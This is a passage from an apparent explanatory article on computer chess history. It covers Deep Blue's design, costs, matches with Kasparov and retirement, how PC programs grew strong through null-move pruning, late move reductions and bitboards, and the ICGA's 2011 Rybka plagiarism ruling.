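Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions per position, so one chip matched a computer running up to 100 billion instructions per second. The team's figures varied widely. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues had assumed 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position for the first version of the chip. Hsu's range for the second version, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, works out at 10,000 to 40,000. All these figures are for copying the chip's calculation, but a PC program could use one that needed fewer instructions. According to Hsu, the fastest commercial program in early 1997, running on a 180 MHz PC, searched at about 7 to 14 percent of a Deep Blue chip's normal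 speed. That is 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, or only about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles per position.

### Three layers of search

The 1997 machine had 30 workstations, each controlling 16 chess chips. They divided a typical 12-ply search into three layers:

1. One workstation, the master, searched the first four plies in software. This produced about a thousand times as many positions as it started with.
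2. All 30 workstations searched those positions four plies further, which multiplied the number by another thousand.
3. The chess chips searched the last four plies and the quiescence search that followed.

The software handled about two-thirds of the depth but less than 1 percent of the positions, so it could spend much longer on each position without slowing the whole machine. This made software the best place for complicated decisions about which lines to extend.

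Hoane's software added to the original singular extensions by also recognizing positions with two or three good replies, and moves that answered a serious threat. Extending the search at every such move would have made it grow out of control, so the software gave each side credit for forced moves and extended a line only when enough credit had built up. If one side used its credit, the other had to give up the same amount. In the 1997 match, the ordinary search reached about 12 plies, while the most forcing lines reached about 40. The designers chose not to use null-move pruning, which was already common in PC programs.

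The extensions greatly increased the number of positions Deep Blue had to search. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, a 12-ply search covers about 2 billion positions, and quiescence search raises this to between 4 and 9 billion. Hsu puts Deep Blue's actual total at close to 40 billion positions per move. Extensions probably account for much of the difference, and imperfect move ordering for some of it.

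That total assumes the usual figure of 200 million positions per second, which was typical for quiet positions. In positions full of forcing moves, the speed fell to about 100 million. It averaged 126 million over the 1997 match, counting only searches longer than a minute. The 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions per second if all of them had been constantly busy, so Deep Blue used roughly an eighth of its capacity.

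Part of the loss came from alpha-beta. The result of searching one move sets the limits for searching the next, so chips working on several moves at once must either wait for those limits or do work a single processor would have skipped. The workstations also had to keep supplying the chips with new positions. Hsu thought better software could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team chose to spend its time on chess knowledge.

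### The 1996 defeat and the 1997 win

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at the normal tournament pace. Kasparov won the second, and they drew the next two. By then he had worked out the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily to take the match 4–2.

Hsu later summed up the problem by calling Deep Thought a tournament grandmaster but "not a match GM". A tournament opponent plays the machine once, but a match opponent can find a weakness in one game and use it in the next. In 1990 Hsu had believed that speed alone was enough, but for the revised chip he made chess knowledge the first priority and speed the second.

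The rules of chess, the search method and the kinds of features Deep Blue's chips could detect were built into their circuits, but the values of those features were adjustable. Before each search, the software calculated new tables of values to suit the position on the board and loaded them into the chips. If the team found that Deep Blue gave an open file too high a value, they could correct it before the next game. If the chips had no circuit for detecting an important pattern, the team could add it to the software's evaluation, but that covered only the upper part of the search, and adding it to the chips meant manufacturing new ones.

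Hsu therefore included a connection for emergency use with an external programmable circuit that could recognize new patterns and change how the chip worked. The team never used it in the 1997 match, but they changed the feature values between games.

After the 1996 defeat, the team redesigned the evaluation function and increased the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Many of these were simple, such as a particular piece on a particular square, so they didn't amount to 8,000 separate ideas about chess. Some of the new features dealt with problems from the games against Kasparov or from practice games against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also wrote software to help adjust the features' values and see the effects.

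The new chip could generate moves that attacked enemy pieces, which allowed it to skip irrelevant moves in the last few plies before quiescence search. It also had a circuit for detecting repeated positions, which stored the last 32 plies and tracked how many pieces stood on different squares from before. A count of zero meant the position had already occurred, and a count of one meant the next move might repeat an earlier position. Each chip was slightly faster than the old one, and the machine had more than twice as many, but the search software changed little.

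Kasparov and Deep Blue played their rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. They drew the next three, and Deep Blue won the last to take the match 3.5–2.5. Hsu calculated Deep Blue's performance rating at about 2875 but warned against taking it too seriously after only six games. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on a single workstation, scored more than 75 percent against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. That suggests a rating above 2700 for Deep Blue Jr., although these were practice games.

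It is hard to say how much the changes improved Deep Blue. Its score against Kasparov rose from 2 points in 1996 to 3.5 in 1997, which by the Elo formula is a gain of about 180 rating points relative to him. With six games in each match, the gain could easily be chance. Regan tried to avoid this problem by rating the moves instead of the results. His method compares each player's choices with those of a much stronger program and estimates the rating of a human who would play equally accurately. It gives Deep Blue 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, with margins of about 200 points either way, so there is no clear improvement. It rates Kasparov's moves at around 2600 in both matches, far below his actual rating. This may be partly because Deep Blue gave him difficult positions, which the method doesn't allow for.

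### How the forecasts fared

Deep Blue never reached the billion positions per second behind the team's forecast of a 3400 rating, and it arrived five years after the earliest date they had suggested. But the rule behind the forecast can be checked at the speed it did reach. At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue was 180 times as fast as Deep Thought, and the extra speed should have added 2.9 plies, or about 580 rating points. Kasparov had originally led Deep Thought by 350 points, so Deep Blue should have been about 230 points stronger than he was and scored 4.7 out of six against him. It scored 3.5, even though Kasparov had no games by the 1997 machine to study beforehand.

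A difference of 1.2 points over six games could be luck. But Deep Blue also had far more chess knowledge than Deep Thought, which the calculation leaves out, so the rule probably overestimated the value of speed against a human champion. The more cautious estimate of 150 million positions per second came closer, since Deep Blue won narrowly at about that speed. Its opponent, though, had less chance to prepare than the estimate assumed.

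Berliner's forecast is harder to judge because it applied only to a machine that searched deeper without more chess knowledge, and IBM increased both depth and knowledge. The team's decision to put knowledge ahead of speed after 1996 supports Berliner's view of what was missing. A match between Kasparov and a machine with Deep Blue's speed and Deep Thought's evaluation function would have settled the question, but nobody held one. Regan places Deep Blue between the two projections.

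## What did the custom machines cost, and what did their owners get?

Belle cost $17,000, roughly one six-hundredth of the price of the supercomputer that ran Cray Blitz, which Belle beat in 1982. *A short history of computer chess* puts the cost of Belle's chips at about $20,000 and says the Crays that later overtook it cost a thousand times more. Neither figure for Belle includes the salaries of Thompson and Condon, which probably cost Bell Labs more than the parts did.

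The comparison also makes Belle look like a slightly better bargain than it was. Belle could only play chess, but a Cray could do other work between tournaments, so nobody spent $10 million on chess alone. Still, two people with a small budget had built a machine that could compete with the fastest general-purpose computers in the world.

### Two machines at Carnegie Mellon

Murray Campbell, who worked on both Hitech and Deep Thought, said that four or five people had designed, built and programmed Hitech (Spicer, 2006, *Oral History of Murray Campbell*). Its chips took several years to get working. It is unclear who paid for them. *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (Lawson, January 1989) reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for all of Carnegie Mellon's computer chess. That would include Hitech, but Lawson gave no amount.

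Five members of the Deep Thought team, including Anantharaman and Browne, wrote to the magazine to correct Lawson's article. In their letter, *Deep thought*, they said their money came from industry, the National Science Foundation and, "to some degree", the Defense Department, but they didn't discuss Hitech's funding. Lawson had also named Hans Berliner, who led Hitech, as the head of the Deep Thought project, and may have confused the two machines' funding as well.

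A DARPA official told Lawson that Deep Thought's methods could help pilots choose a route across a battlefield. The team replied that the machine was useless for navigation and quoted Thompson's remark that the only military use for Belle was "to drop it from an airplane and kill someone."

Deep Thought began with a disagreement about Hitech's design. In 1985 Berliner's group asked Feng-hsiung Hsu to help design evaluation circuits for Hitech, which would be divided among 64 chips as its move generator was. Hsu told Spicer (2005), in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, that he thought this was an expensive way to build a chess machine and wrote Berliner a note proposing a single chip instead. Berliner was furious. Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, warned him that he would have to work fast because there was a rival team in the same department. Hsu gave himself six months to build the move generator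 because he believed Thompson and Condon had built Belle in that time.

The students had almost no budget. According to Campbell, no faculty member took part, and the students borrowed a workstation and scrounged parts from around the department. After ChipTest won the 1987 North American championship, Kung gave them about $5,000 to build its successor, Deep Thought. The new machine was more than four times as fast as Belle for less than a third of the cost, but the $5,000 leaves out the students' time and the equipment they borrowed. It probably also leaves out the move-generator chips, since Hsu had already designed them and had working ones to spare. About 20 of the leftover chips later went into IBM's interim machine, Deep Thought 2.

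### What IBM spent on Deep Blue

Peter Brown, an IBM employee, had taken time off to study for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon while students there were building Deep Thought. IBM's project began when he told the company's managers about them. Campbell thought IBM had several reasons to hire the team: its research center wanted good people whatever they worked on, a chess machine would be a way to study parallel computing, and a successful one would bring what IBM's researchers called "luster", meaning scientific prestige.

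The team stayed small. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) lists five members: Hsu, Campbell, Joseph Hoane, C. J. Tan and Jerry Brody. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) mentions six, perhaps including the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who worked on the machine full-time from August 1996. Other grandmasters helped test it, and Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a backgammon program, used neural networks to help tune its evaluation function.

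Most of the project's time went into the new chess chip, which took more than three years to design. Hsu had to test the design in software that ran at least a thousand times slower than the finished chip would, so some realistic tests would have taken months. Early chips had faults, and the ones used in the 1996 match arrived only three weeks before it. The machine crashed during the match because of programming errors the team hadn't had time to find.

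The best-known estimate of the total cost comes from a newspaper article, *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007). It reported that beating Kasparov had cost IBM "about $5 million", without giving a source or saying what the figure covered. The article contrasted this with the $137.50 price of the home version of Deep Fritz, a PC program that beat the next world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006.

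By a rough calculation, $5 million is believable as the cost of the chess team, but it leaves little or nothing for the supercomputer. Three main research posts from late 1989 to May 1997 come to about 23 years of work. If each year cost IBM $150,000 in salary and overheads, which is only a guess, those posts cost about $3.5 million. The remaining $1.5 million would have had to cover Tan, Brody, the grandmasters, making the chips and the matches.

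The RS/6000 SP is hard to price because IBM already made and sold it. The team used it to avoid designing a complete computer. Spicer suggested to Hsu that the team once had to compete with a customer for a machine on the factory floor. Hsu said only that getting one had taken "a little bit more work" for the first match and had been no problem for the second. If IBM diverted a machine it could have sold, the cost to the company was the lost or delayed sale, which may have been much less than the list price.

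The rematch had a prize fund of $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. IBM put up the money and its own machine won, so its net payment was $400,000. Ticket sales could have recovered at most $75,000, from six full houses of 500 people at $25 each.

### The Fredkin Prize

The builders also had a prize to aim for. In 1980 Carnegie Mellon established the Fredkin Prize for the first computer to beat a world champion, with smaller awards for progress along the way:

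| Award | Achievement | Machine | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Playing at master level | Belle | Ken Thompson and Joe Condon |
| $10,000 | Playing at grandmaster level over 25 rated games in a row | Deep Thought | Five Carnegie Mellon graduate students |
| $100,000 | Beating the world champion | Deep Blue | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane |

Sources disagree about the standard for the second award. The table follows Hsu and colleagues, while the Chess Programming Wiki says the award was for reaching International Master level. The Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware* calls the standard grandmaster level but puts the threshold at 2400, the rating for an International Master. The table's stricter standard is more likely, because Hitech would have had a strong claim to the award if passing 2400 had been enough.

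Belle's $5,000 award covered less than a third of the machine's cost. Deep Thought's award was twice the grant that Kung had given the team. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported that the three researchers would split the final award. The money made no real difference to a project on IBM's scale. Hsu remembered the ceremony fondly because an audience of AI researchers gave the team a standing ovation, whereas some spectators at the match in New York had booed them.

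### How much was the publicity worth?

Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM valued the "free favorable advertising" from the 1996 match at more than $250 million and the publicity from the 1997 rematch at $500 million. Deep Blue lost the 1996 match, but IBM's estimate for that match alone was 50 times the reported cost of the whole project.

The rematch attracted huge attention. IBM had prepared a press room for 90 people, but more than 300 journalists received accreditation. Hoekenga cites a marketing survey from three years later in which Deep Blue was about as well known as Batman. Hsu reported 78 million hits on IBM's website, though opening one web page can produce several hits because each file requested counts as one.

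This attention is much harder to value in dollars. Publicists count an "impression" each time one person sees or hears about something. Hoekenga gives IBM's estimate as more than three billion impressions, while Hsu's figure for the rematch alone was five to seven billion. Dividing $500 million by these totals gives between 7 and 17 cents per impression, with a magazine cover story valued the same as a passing joke on television. Such an estimate reflects what similar exposure might have cost to buy, and doesn't show that IBM sold any more computers.

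Some of the coverage was unfavorable. Many reports presented the match as a defeat for humanity. After the third game Kasparov suggested that people had helped the machine to cheat, and the accusation dominated the next day's reports. He repeated it after the last game, again without evidence, but Schaeffer and Plaat found that most coverage of that game ignored it. They shared his concern that IBM, as both contestant and sponsor, was paying all the supposedly impartial people involved. But they did not question the officials' integrity, and they noted that Kasparov had not complained about the arrangement in 1996, when he won.

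Despite these problems, the publicity was probably worth more than the project cost. IBM's two estimates of its value add up to $750 million, and even 1 percent of that, $7.5 million, would exceed the $5 million cost. That cost excludes the supercomputer and IBM's publicity campaign, but the project could still have paid for itself as advertising even if the estimates were far too high.

The share price is weaker evidence. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, IBM's shares rose by more than $4 after Deep Blue won the second game and by more than $10 after it won the match, reaching a new high. They don't compare the rise with the rest of the stock market or consider other news about IBM. A $10 rise adds $1 billion to a company's value for every 100 million shares, and IBM had several hundred million. If the win caused the whole rise, investors valued it at several times IBM's own generous estimate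 of the publicity, so other causes probably account for much of the increase.

### Did the technology have other uses?

IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, also credits the machine with advances in financial modeling, data mining and drug development. It says IBM went on to develop other highly parallel computers, including Blue Gene, and drew on its experience with Deep Blue when it opened its Deep Computing Institute in 1999.

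When Spicer asked how Deep Blue could help with problems such as oil exploration, Hsu replied that the chess chip itself could not. He thought the general idea of dividing the work between an ordinary computer and special circuits could be reused, but only for fairly specialized problems.

IBM's examples are difficult to trace back to the chess project. The company history doesn't name a drug, a financial product or a component of a later computer that came from Deep Blue. Finance and drug research could use a fast parallel computer, but IBM was already selling the RS/6000 SP before the team added chess chips to it. IBM's researchers may well have learned something from Deep Blue about dividing difficult work among many processors, and the project certainly advertised the SP, but there is little evidence of a larger technical return.

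### Why did Deep Blue stop playing?

Immediately after the rematch, Kasparov challenged IBM to another match. He proposed ten games over 20 days that autumn, with an independent organizer and the whole prize going to the winner. He also wanted to see the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance. The match never took place. AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) says IBM retired the machine within months, and one of its two cabinets went to the Smithsonian.

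IBM's history gives no reason for retiring Deep Blue. Hsu told Spicer that once the machine had beaten the champion, the press was less interested in seeing it happen again, which made another match less likely. That fits the economics, since IBM had already received most of the publicity and a third match would have risked the reputation it earned from the second. The terms Kasparov wanted would also have taken control of the event away from IBM and let him study the machine's games.

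IBM retired Deep Blue far too early for anyone to measure its strength reliably. The 1997 machine had played only six public games, all against Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take his chances, and that a more positional player such as Anatoly Karpov might have given Deep Blue trouble. More matches could have tested both ideas.

Deep Blue's retirement also ruled out games against later PC programs. Testers can install an old PC program and play it against a new one, but Deep Blue's evaluation function was built into chips that nobody else had. Hsu thought that even in 2005 the function would be hard to reproduce at full speed on other computers because its chess knowledge required so much calculation. When Spicer asked Campbell that year how Deep Blue compared with the best commercial programs, Campbell called the comparison "pretty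 hard to do".

Apart from the moves, the main evidence from the match is the machine's printed record of its analysis. Kasparov asked for the printouts during the match, and IBM refused. Hoekenga says IBM handed them over the day after the match ended, but Kasparov wrote later that month that he still didn't have the complete set. The printouts list the lines of play that Deep Blue searched, but not the reasons it chose one over another.

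## How did PC programs become strong without special chips?

In 1990 Hsu agreed that the best commercial chess computers had "something extra" that his own machines lacked. It had to be in the software, because these computers used ordinary microprocessors. Most were dedicated chess computers, with a built-in board and no other use, but their programmers could later move the same ideas to a PC.

Richard Lang (Genius) in Britain and Ed Schröder (Rebel) and Frans Morsch (Fritz) in the Netherlands wrote programs for dedicated chess computers before selling their PC programs. Amir Ban and Shay Bushinsky wrote Junior in Israel, and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen wrote Shredder in Germany. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master, told LatestChess in an interview on Chess Daily News that he had started Rybka in March 2003 and worked on it full-time from October 2005. The player profile *Rybka (Computer)* lists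 his wife, Iweta, as Rybka's main tester and names two people who prepared its opening book.

Commercial PC chess programs competed for the same customers, who could compare their ratings on the SSDF list. They ran on the same kinds of processor, so a programmer could get ahead only by using the processor better. Programmers also benefited from keeping good methods secret.

### Munich, 1994

On May 20, 1994, Intel held a tournament of five-minute games in Munich. The players were 17 grandmasters, with an average rating of 2625, and Fritz, which ran on a 90 MHz Pentium. ChessBase (2021), the company that publishes Fritz, reports that the program beat nine of the grandmasters, including Kasparov, Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik. Fritz shared first place with Kasparov and had a performance rating above 2800. In 1992 Kasparov had won 31 of about 35 casual fast games against an earlier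 version and lost four.

Kasparov won the play-off 4–1, William Hartston reported in the Independent (*Kasparov is the only man able to beat Fritz*, 1994). The newspaper's follow-up, *Fritz makes short work of Nigel* (1994), shows how much the grandmasters had helped the program. Kramnik lost a knight for nothing within 11 moves. Boris Gelfand turned down a draw in an endgame and lost six moves later, and Nigel Short lost a level endgame by trying to win it. Kasparov had tried a sacrificial attack in the tournament, which Fritz repelled, but he avoided such risks in the play-off.

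Players make fewer of these mistakes when they have more time. ChessBase gives Fritz a performance rating of 2452 at an open tournament in Bad Godesberg and 2554 at another in Katowice in May 1995. These results put Fritz around the level of an International Master or an ordinary grandmaster, although it could compete with the world's best in five-minute games.

### Null-move pruning

Morsch said that Fritz was "built around so-called null-move search", which made it ten times as fast. A null move is a pass, which the rules of chess don't allow but a program can try during a search. Moving is nearly always better than passing, so a side that would still stand well after a pass can be expected to stand at least as well after its best real move.

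Suppose White is to move, ten plies before the end of the search, and is a rook ahead. Elsewhere in the tree, Black has already found a way to hold White to +1, so Black will avoid this position if White can get +1 or more from it. The program then takes these steps:

1. It makes sure that White is not in check, since White can't ignore a check, and that the previous move was not also a pass.
2. It passes for White, so Black is now to move.
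3. It searches Black's replies to a smaller depth than usual. A real move by White would leave nine plies to search. With a depth reduction, called *R*, of 2, the pass leaves seven.
4. If White still scores at least +1, the program drops the position. Otherwise, it searches White's real moves in the normal way.

If each ply multiplies the work by six, a seven-ply search takes one thirty-sixth as much work as a nine-ply search. The program therefore saves about 97 percent of the work of searching even one real move when the pass works, and adds about 3 percent when it fails. It can repeat the test throughout the tree, including inside the shortened searches, as Donninger described in detail in 1993.

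The method works so often because most positions in a full-width search come from moves no sensible player would make. If one player has just given away a rook, the other can usually pass and still be ahead, and a short search is enough to confirm this.

Null-move pruning gives the wrong answer in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move makes matters worse. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, and Black, to move, has only a king on e8. Black's only legal move is to f7, after which White moves the king to d7 and will get a new queen. If Black could pass, White would have to move and the game would be a draw, because White could only abandon the pawn or leave Black with no legal move. The null-move search therefore scores a lost position as a draw.

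Zugzwang is rare while many pieces remain but common in endgames with only kings and pawns, so programs usually switch off null-move pruning in those endgames. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that zugzwang matters more in Othello than in chess, and that Othello programs either avoid null moves or use them differently.

The shortened search can also miss a threat that takes too many moves to carry out. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2002), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, measured this risk with their own program, Genesis. They gave it 138 tactical test positions and 353 problems in which one side can force checkmate in five moves, and searched all of them ten plies deep:

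| Depth reduction | Positions searched in the tactical test | Tactical positions solved, out of 138 | Mates found, out of 353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 347 |
| *R* = 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 | 292 |
| *R* = 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 | 286 |
| *R* = 3, with verification | 1.4 billion | 71 | 340 |

A checkmate in five moves takes nine plies, so a full-width ten-ply search should find all 353. With *R* = 2, Genesis missed 61 of them. The last row shows the results of David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's remedy. When a pass suggests that the program can drop a position, the program first checks by searching the real moves one ply shallower than usual. This recovers most of the missed mates and also detects most cases of zugzwang.

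Comparing searches at equal depth makes null-move pruning look worse than it is, because a program can use the time it saves to search deeper. In the tactical test, *R* = 1 searched 1.7 billion positions at nine plies and solved 64 of the test positions. With slightly more work, *R* = 2 reached ten plies and solved 66. The gain is small, but the savings grow with depth. *R* = 1 searched 2.7 times as many positions as *R* = 2 at nine plies and 5.8 times as many at ten. Most early null-move programs used the cautious *R* = 1, and *R* = 2 or more became standard later.

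### Late move reductions

Null-move pruning saves work where the side to move is already doing well, but not where none of the available moves is good enough. In those positions, alpha-beta has to search every move to prove that they all fail. Late move reductions reduce the work needed for this proof.

The program first ranks the moves using what it has learned from earlier searches. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, it typically searches the first three or four to full depth. If none is good enough, the rest probably aren't either, so it searches many of them less deeply. If one of these does better than expected, the program searches it again to full depth. It can still miss a good move that it ranked low if the shorter search doesn't go deep enough to show why the move is good. Programs usually reduce the depth less for checks and replies to check.

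Early versions took one ply off each late move. Modern programs take off more as the search gets deeper and the move's rank gets lower. Ethereal, a free program, uses this formula for moves other than captures and promotions:

reduction = 0.7844 + ln(depth) × ln(moves played) / 2.4696

With 12 plies left to search, the reduction is 2.4 plies for the fifth move and 3.8 for the twentieth, before rounding.

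Regan explains why late-move reductions lower the effective branching factor so much. Alpha-beta with well-ordered moves leaves the factor at about √35, or 6. If the reductions save so much work on late moves that searching all 35 moves takes no more work than searching four would, the factor drops to √4, or 2. In practice it can fall even lower.

*Chess AI* (2021) credits the idea to a 1989 paper by David Levy, David Broughton and Mark Taylor. It became popular only in 2005, when two programs with freely available code, Fruit and Glaurung, used it.

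In *Question about Fruit*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, Tord Romstad, who wrote Glaurung, said that "almost nobody believed in" the technique at first, although a basic version takes only a few minutes to write. He recalled recommending it on the forum for about a year before anyone tried it. Robert Hyatt, the main programmer of Cray Blitz, added that in his tests it helped as much at a fraction of a second per move as at much longer times. If so, slow processors did not cause the delay, and 1990s programs could have used the technique too.

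### The chessboard as a 64-bit number

A chessboard has 64 squares, so a program can store one fact about every square in a 64-bit number, called a bitboard. One number might mark all the white rooks and another all the squares a particular rook can reach. A processor that handles 64 bits at once can combine facts about the whole board in one instruction.

Regan gives the example of a rook on b2. The program assigns each square a bit, numbered row by row from 0 for a1 to 63 for h8, so b2 is bit 9. On an empty second rank, the rook can reach bit 8 and bits 10 to 15. If a friendly piece then arrives on e2, which is bit 12, the program subtracts 1 from 2¹² to get a number with bits 0 to 11 switched on. It keeps only the rook's squares whose bits are on in that number, which leaves a2, c2 and d2. The update takes two processor cycles, whereas an ordinary program would step along the rank one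 square at a time.

Programmers had discussed bitboards since the late 1950s. Until AMD introduced a 64-bit PC processor in 2003, most PC processors handled only 32 bits at a time, so they had to do each operation on a 64-bit bitboard in two halves. Later processors gained an instruction that counts the bits switched on in a number, which programs can use to count the squares a piece can reach. Bitboards let ordinary processors work on many squares at once, as Belle did with its 64 transmitters and receivers, but only to a small extent, because a program still has to process different pieces and directions one after another. Regan argues that bitboards reduced the advantage of special hardware.

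### How deep could a PC search?

If every ply multiplies the number of positions by the effective branching factor, the depth a machine reaches in three minutes is

depth = log(positions per second × 180) / log(branching factor)

This ignores quiescence search and extensions, but it allows a rough comparison between a PC and Deep Blue at its average speed in 1997:

| Machine | Positions per second | Branching factor | Depth in plies |
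|---|---|---|---|
| PC program | 1 million | 6 | 10.6 |
| PC program | 1 million | 3 | 17.3 |
| PC program | 1 million | 2 | 27.4 |
| Deep Blue | 126 million | 6 | 13.3 |

With full-width search, the PC is almost three plies behind. It would have to reduce its branching factor to about 4.2 to catch up. Without that reduction, a machine would have to search about 160 billion positions per second to reach 17.3 plies.

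In David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's tests on 869 middlegame positions, going from nine to 11 plies multiplied the work by an average of 4.4 per ply with null-move pruning at *R* = 2, and by just over 3 at *R* = 3. Null-move pruning alone could therefore let a PC search nearly as deep as Deep Blue, or deeper. Reducing the factor to 2 or below also requires late move reductions.

Extra speed also adds more search depth when the branching factor is lower. Doubling a machine's speed adds about 0.4 of a ply at a branching factor of 6, but a whole ply at a factor of 2. Faster processors and selective search therefore each increased the benefit of the other.

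These depths are nominal, because a program that reports 27 plies has searched most lines much less deeply. *Chess AI* notes that Stockfish likewise looks beyond the reported depth in promising lines and stops short of it in others. The 61 mates that Genesis missed all lay within the ten plies it had supposedly searched. A selective search to 17 plies therefore covers less than a full-width search to 17 plies, and the table can't show that such a program would have beaten Deep Blue. Deep Blue also searched its most forcing lines to about 40 plies.

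### Why did Deep Blue do without null-move pruning?

The Deep Blue team knew the null-move heuristic well. Team member Murray Campbell had tested it with Gordon Goetsch, who worked with him on Hitech. Others had already used it in programs that solved tactical problems, and Goetsch and Campbell adapted it for complete chess programs. Their 1990 paper, *Experiments with the Null-Move Heuristic*, reported that it could speed up a search "with only a small chance of error".

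In 2002 the team said it had wanted Deep Blue to search every line to a reasonable minimum depth, to guard against simple mistakes. A machine with 480 chips could do this more easily than a PC could. Deep Blue was already searching about 12 plies deep, and Kasparov was so good at finding weaknesses that one oversight could have decided the six-game match. The team also preferred to use its limited time to work on chess knowledge.

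Deep Blue gave up search depth by avoiding null-move pruning as a precaution. If the technique had cut its branching factor from 6 to 4.4, its nominal depth would have risen from 13.3 plies to about 16. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because Deep Blue spent much of its effort on forcing lines, where passing a turn is seldom possible or safe. In 2002 the team acknowledged that research on pruning offered ways to improve the machine.

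Years earlier, PC programmers had chosen to prune some moves rather than search them all to full depth. *Adaptive Null-Move Pruning*, by Heinz, dates the decline of full-width search to around 1990, when null moves became popular in microcomputer programs. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu found that programs using null-move pruning had won every world computer championship since 1992. They called Deep Blue "probably the last brute-force searcher". That description is a little unfair given Deep Blue's elaborate extensions, but the machine did search ordinary moves to a set depth without taking the risk of dropping some of them.

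### What did PC programs inherit?

The makers of PC programs could build on publicly known techniques, including alpha-beta, iterative deepening and the transposition table. Researchers and commercial programmers also read the same journal and met at the same tournaments, all run by the International Computer Chess Association, later renamed the International Computer Games Association (ICGA).

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) traces the first mention of null-move pruning in the research literature to Georgy Adelson-Velsky and colleagues, the Soviet group behind the program Kaissa. Don Beal, a researcher in London, published experiments with it in 1989, a year before Goetsch and Campbell. But commercial programmers may not have learned it from these papers. One participant in the forum thread *Question about Fruit* had the impression that it was Morsch's "secret weapon" in dedicated computers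 for some time. The comment gives no date, so it doesn't show whether Morsch was using the technique before 1989. If he was, he either worked it out himself or developed it from the older Soviet idea.

The endgame tables owe more to a builder of custom machines, Ken Thompson. He computed the results of every ending with up to five pieces, and then of those with six pieces and no pawns. Six-piece endings could take up to 243 moves to reach a winning capture. PC programs later used a popular set of tables by Eugene Nalimov, which count the moves to checkmate instead of to a capture. Nalimov had to calculate new tables, but Thompson had already shown that complete five-piece tables were possible and useful.

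Hyatt drew on his experience with the supercomputer program Cray Blitz to write its PC successor, Crafty, which used bitboards. He published the code, so anyone who wanted to write a chess program could study a strong working example. In 1999 he also published a method of storing rotated copies of the board, which lets a program handle files and diagonals as easily as ranks.

Fruit had an even greater influence. Fabien Letouzey, a French programmer, wrote it alone and released the code of version 2.1 in 2005. That year it came second to Zappa at the world computer championship in Reykjavik. Chessengeria, a chess programming blog, says it was the only entry running on a single processor. Dann Corbit, a participant in *Question about Fruit*, attributed its strength mostly to "solid, bug-free programming" and its clever use of reductions. Letouzey later gave the copyright to the Free Software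 Foundation, and version 2.1 became the basis of GNU Chess 6, according to the GNU Project's *Background of v6*.

Fruit's release let programmers read the source code of a leading program after years of guessing at their rivals' methods. Riis (2012), in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)*, argues that most programs benefited legally from Fruit. Rajlich had made a similar point in a December 2005 interview, naming Fritz, Zappa, Rybka and several others as programs that had improved sharply after Fruit's release.

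### The Rybka dispute

Rajlich released the first strong version of Rybka in December 2005, and the program won the world computer championship every year from 2007 to 2010. In a 2005 interview, quoted in the forum discussion *FIDE Rules on ICGA*, he said he had gone through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things". Using another program's ideas was allowed, but his critics accused him of copying Fruit's code.

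In June 2011 the ICGA stripped Rybka of its four titles and its shared second place from 2006, banned Rajlich for life and demanded his prize money back. David Levy, the ICGA's president, who had once lost to Deep Thought, announced the decision in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011). The ICGA's executive members had voted 5–0 that Rajlich had plagiarized Crafty and Fruit. The relevant rule began, "Each program must be the original work of the entering developers." It also required entrants whose programs contained or derived from other people's code to name those authors.

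Rybka's code was secret, so the investigators reconstructed it from the version Rajlich sold. They compared their reconstruction with Fruit's code and pointed to close similarities, including some in the piece-square tables, which give each piece a value for every square it might stand on. Levy called the evidence overwhelming. He said Rajlich was repeatedly invited to defend himself but answered only with an email denying that Rybka contained other people's game-playing code, apart from standard exceptions.

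Rajlich maintained that the reconstruction was not his code. His objection has some merit, because turning a program into machine instructions discards much of what its author wrote, and two programmers using the same idea can produce similar instructions. Rybka also stored the board as bitboards, while Fruit used an array of squares, so Rajlich couldn't have copied large parts of Fruit unchanged. Riis argued in the fourth part of his defense that other programmers' analyses had refuted the piece-square evidence.

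Rajlich's defenders also objected to the procedure. On his website, rebel13.nl, Rebel author Ed Schröder argues that the rules let officials inspect a program during a tournament but not cancel its results years later. He also disputes that Rajlich failed to cooperate, and says the ICGA refused him an appeal. Hyatt, one of the three people who ran the investigation, had written one of the programs Rajlich was accused of copying, so the panel was not fully independent of the parties.

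SonofPearl's *Rybka Ban Reaffirmed by ICGA* reports that the ICGA rejected these objections and reaffirmed the ban in January 2012, and that Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, published a technical reply to Riis. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, a later academic account by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, also upheld the finding, but it is not an independent review because Levy co-wrote it.

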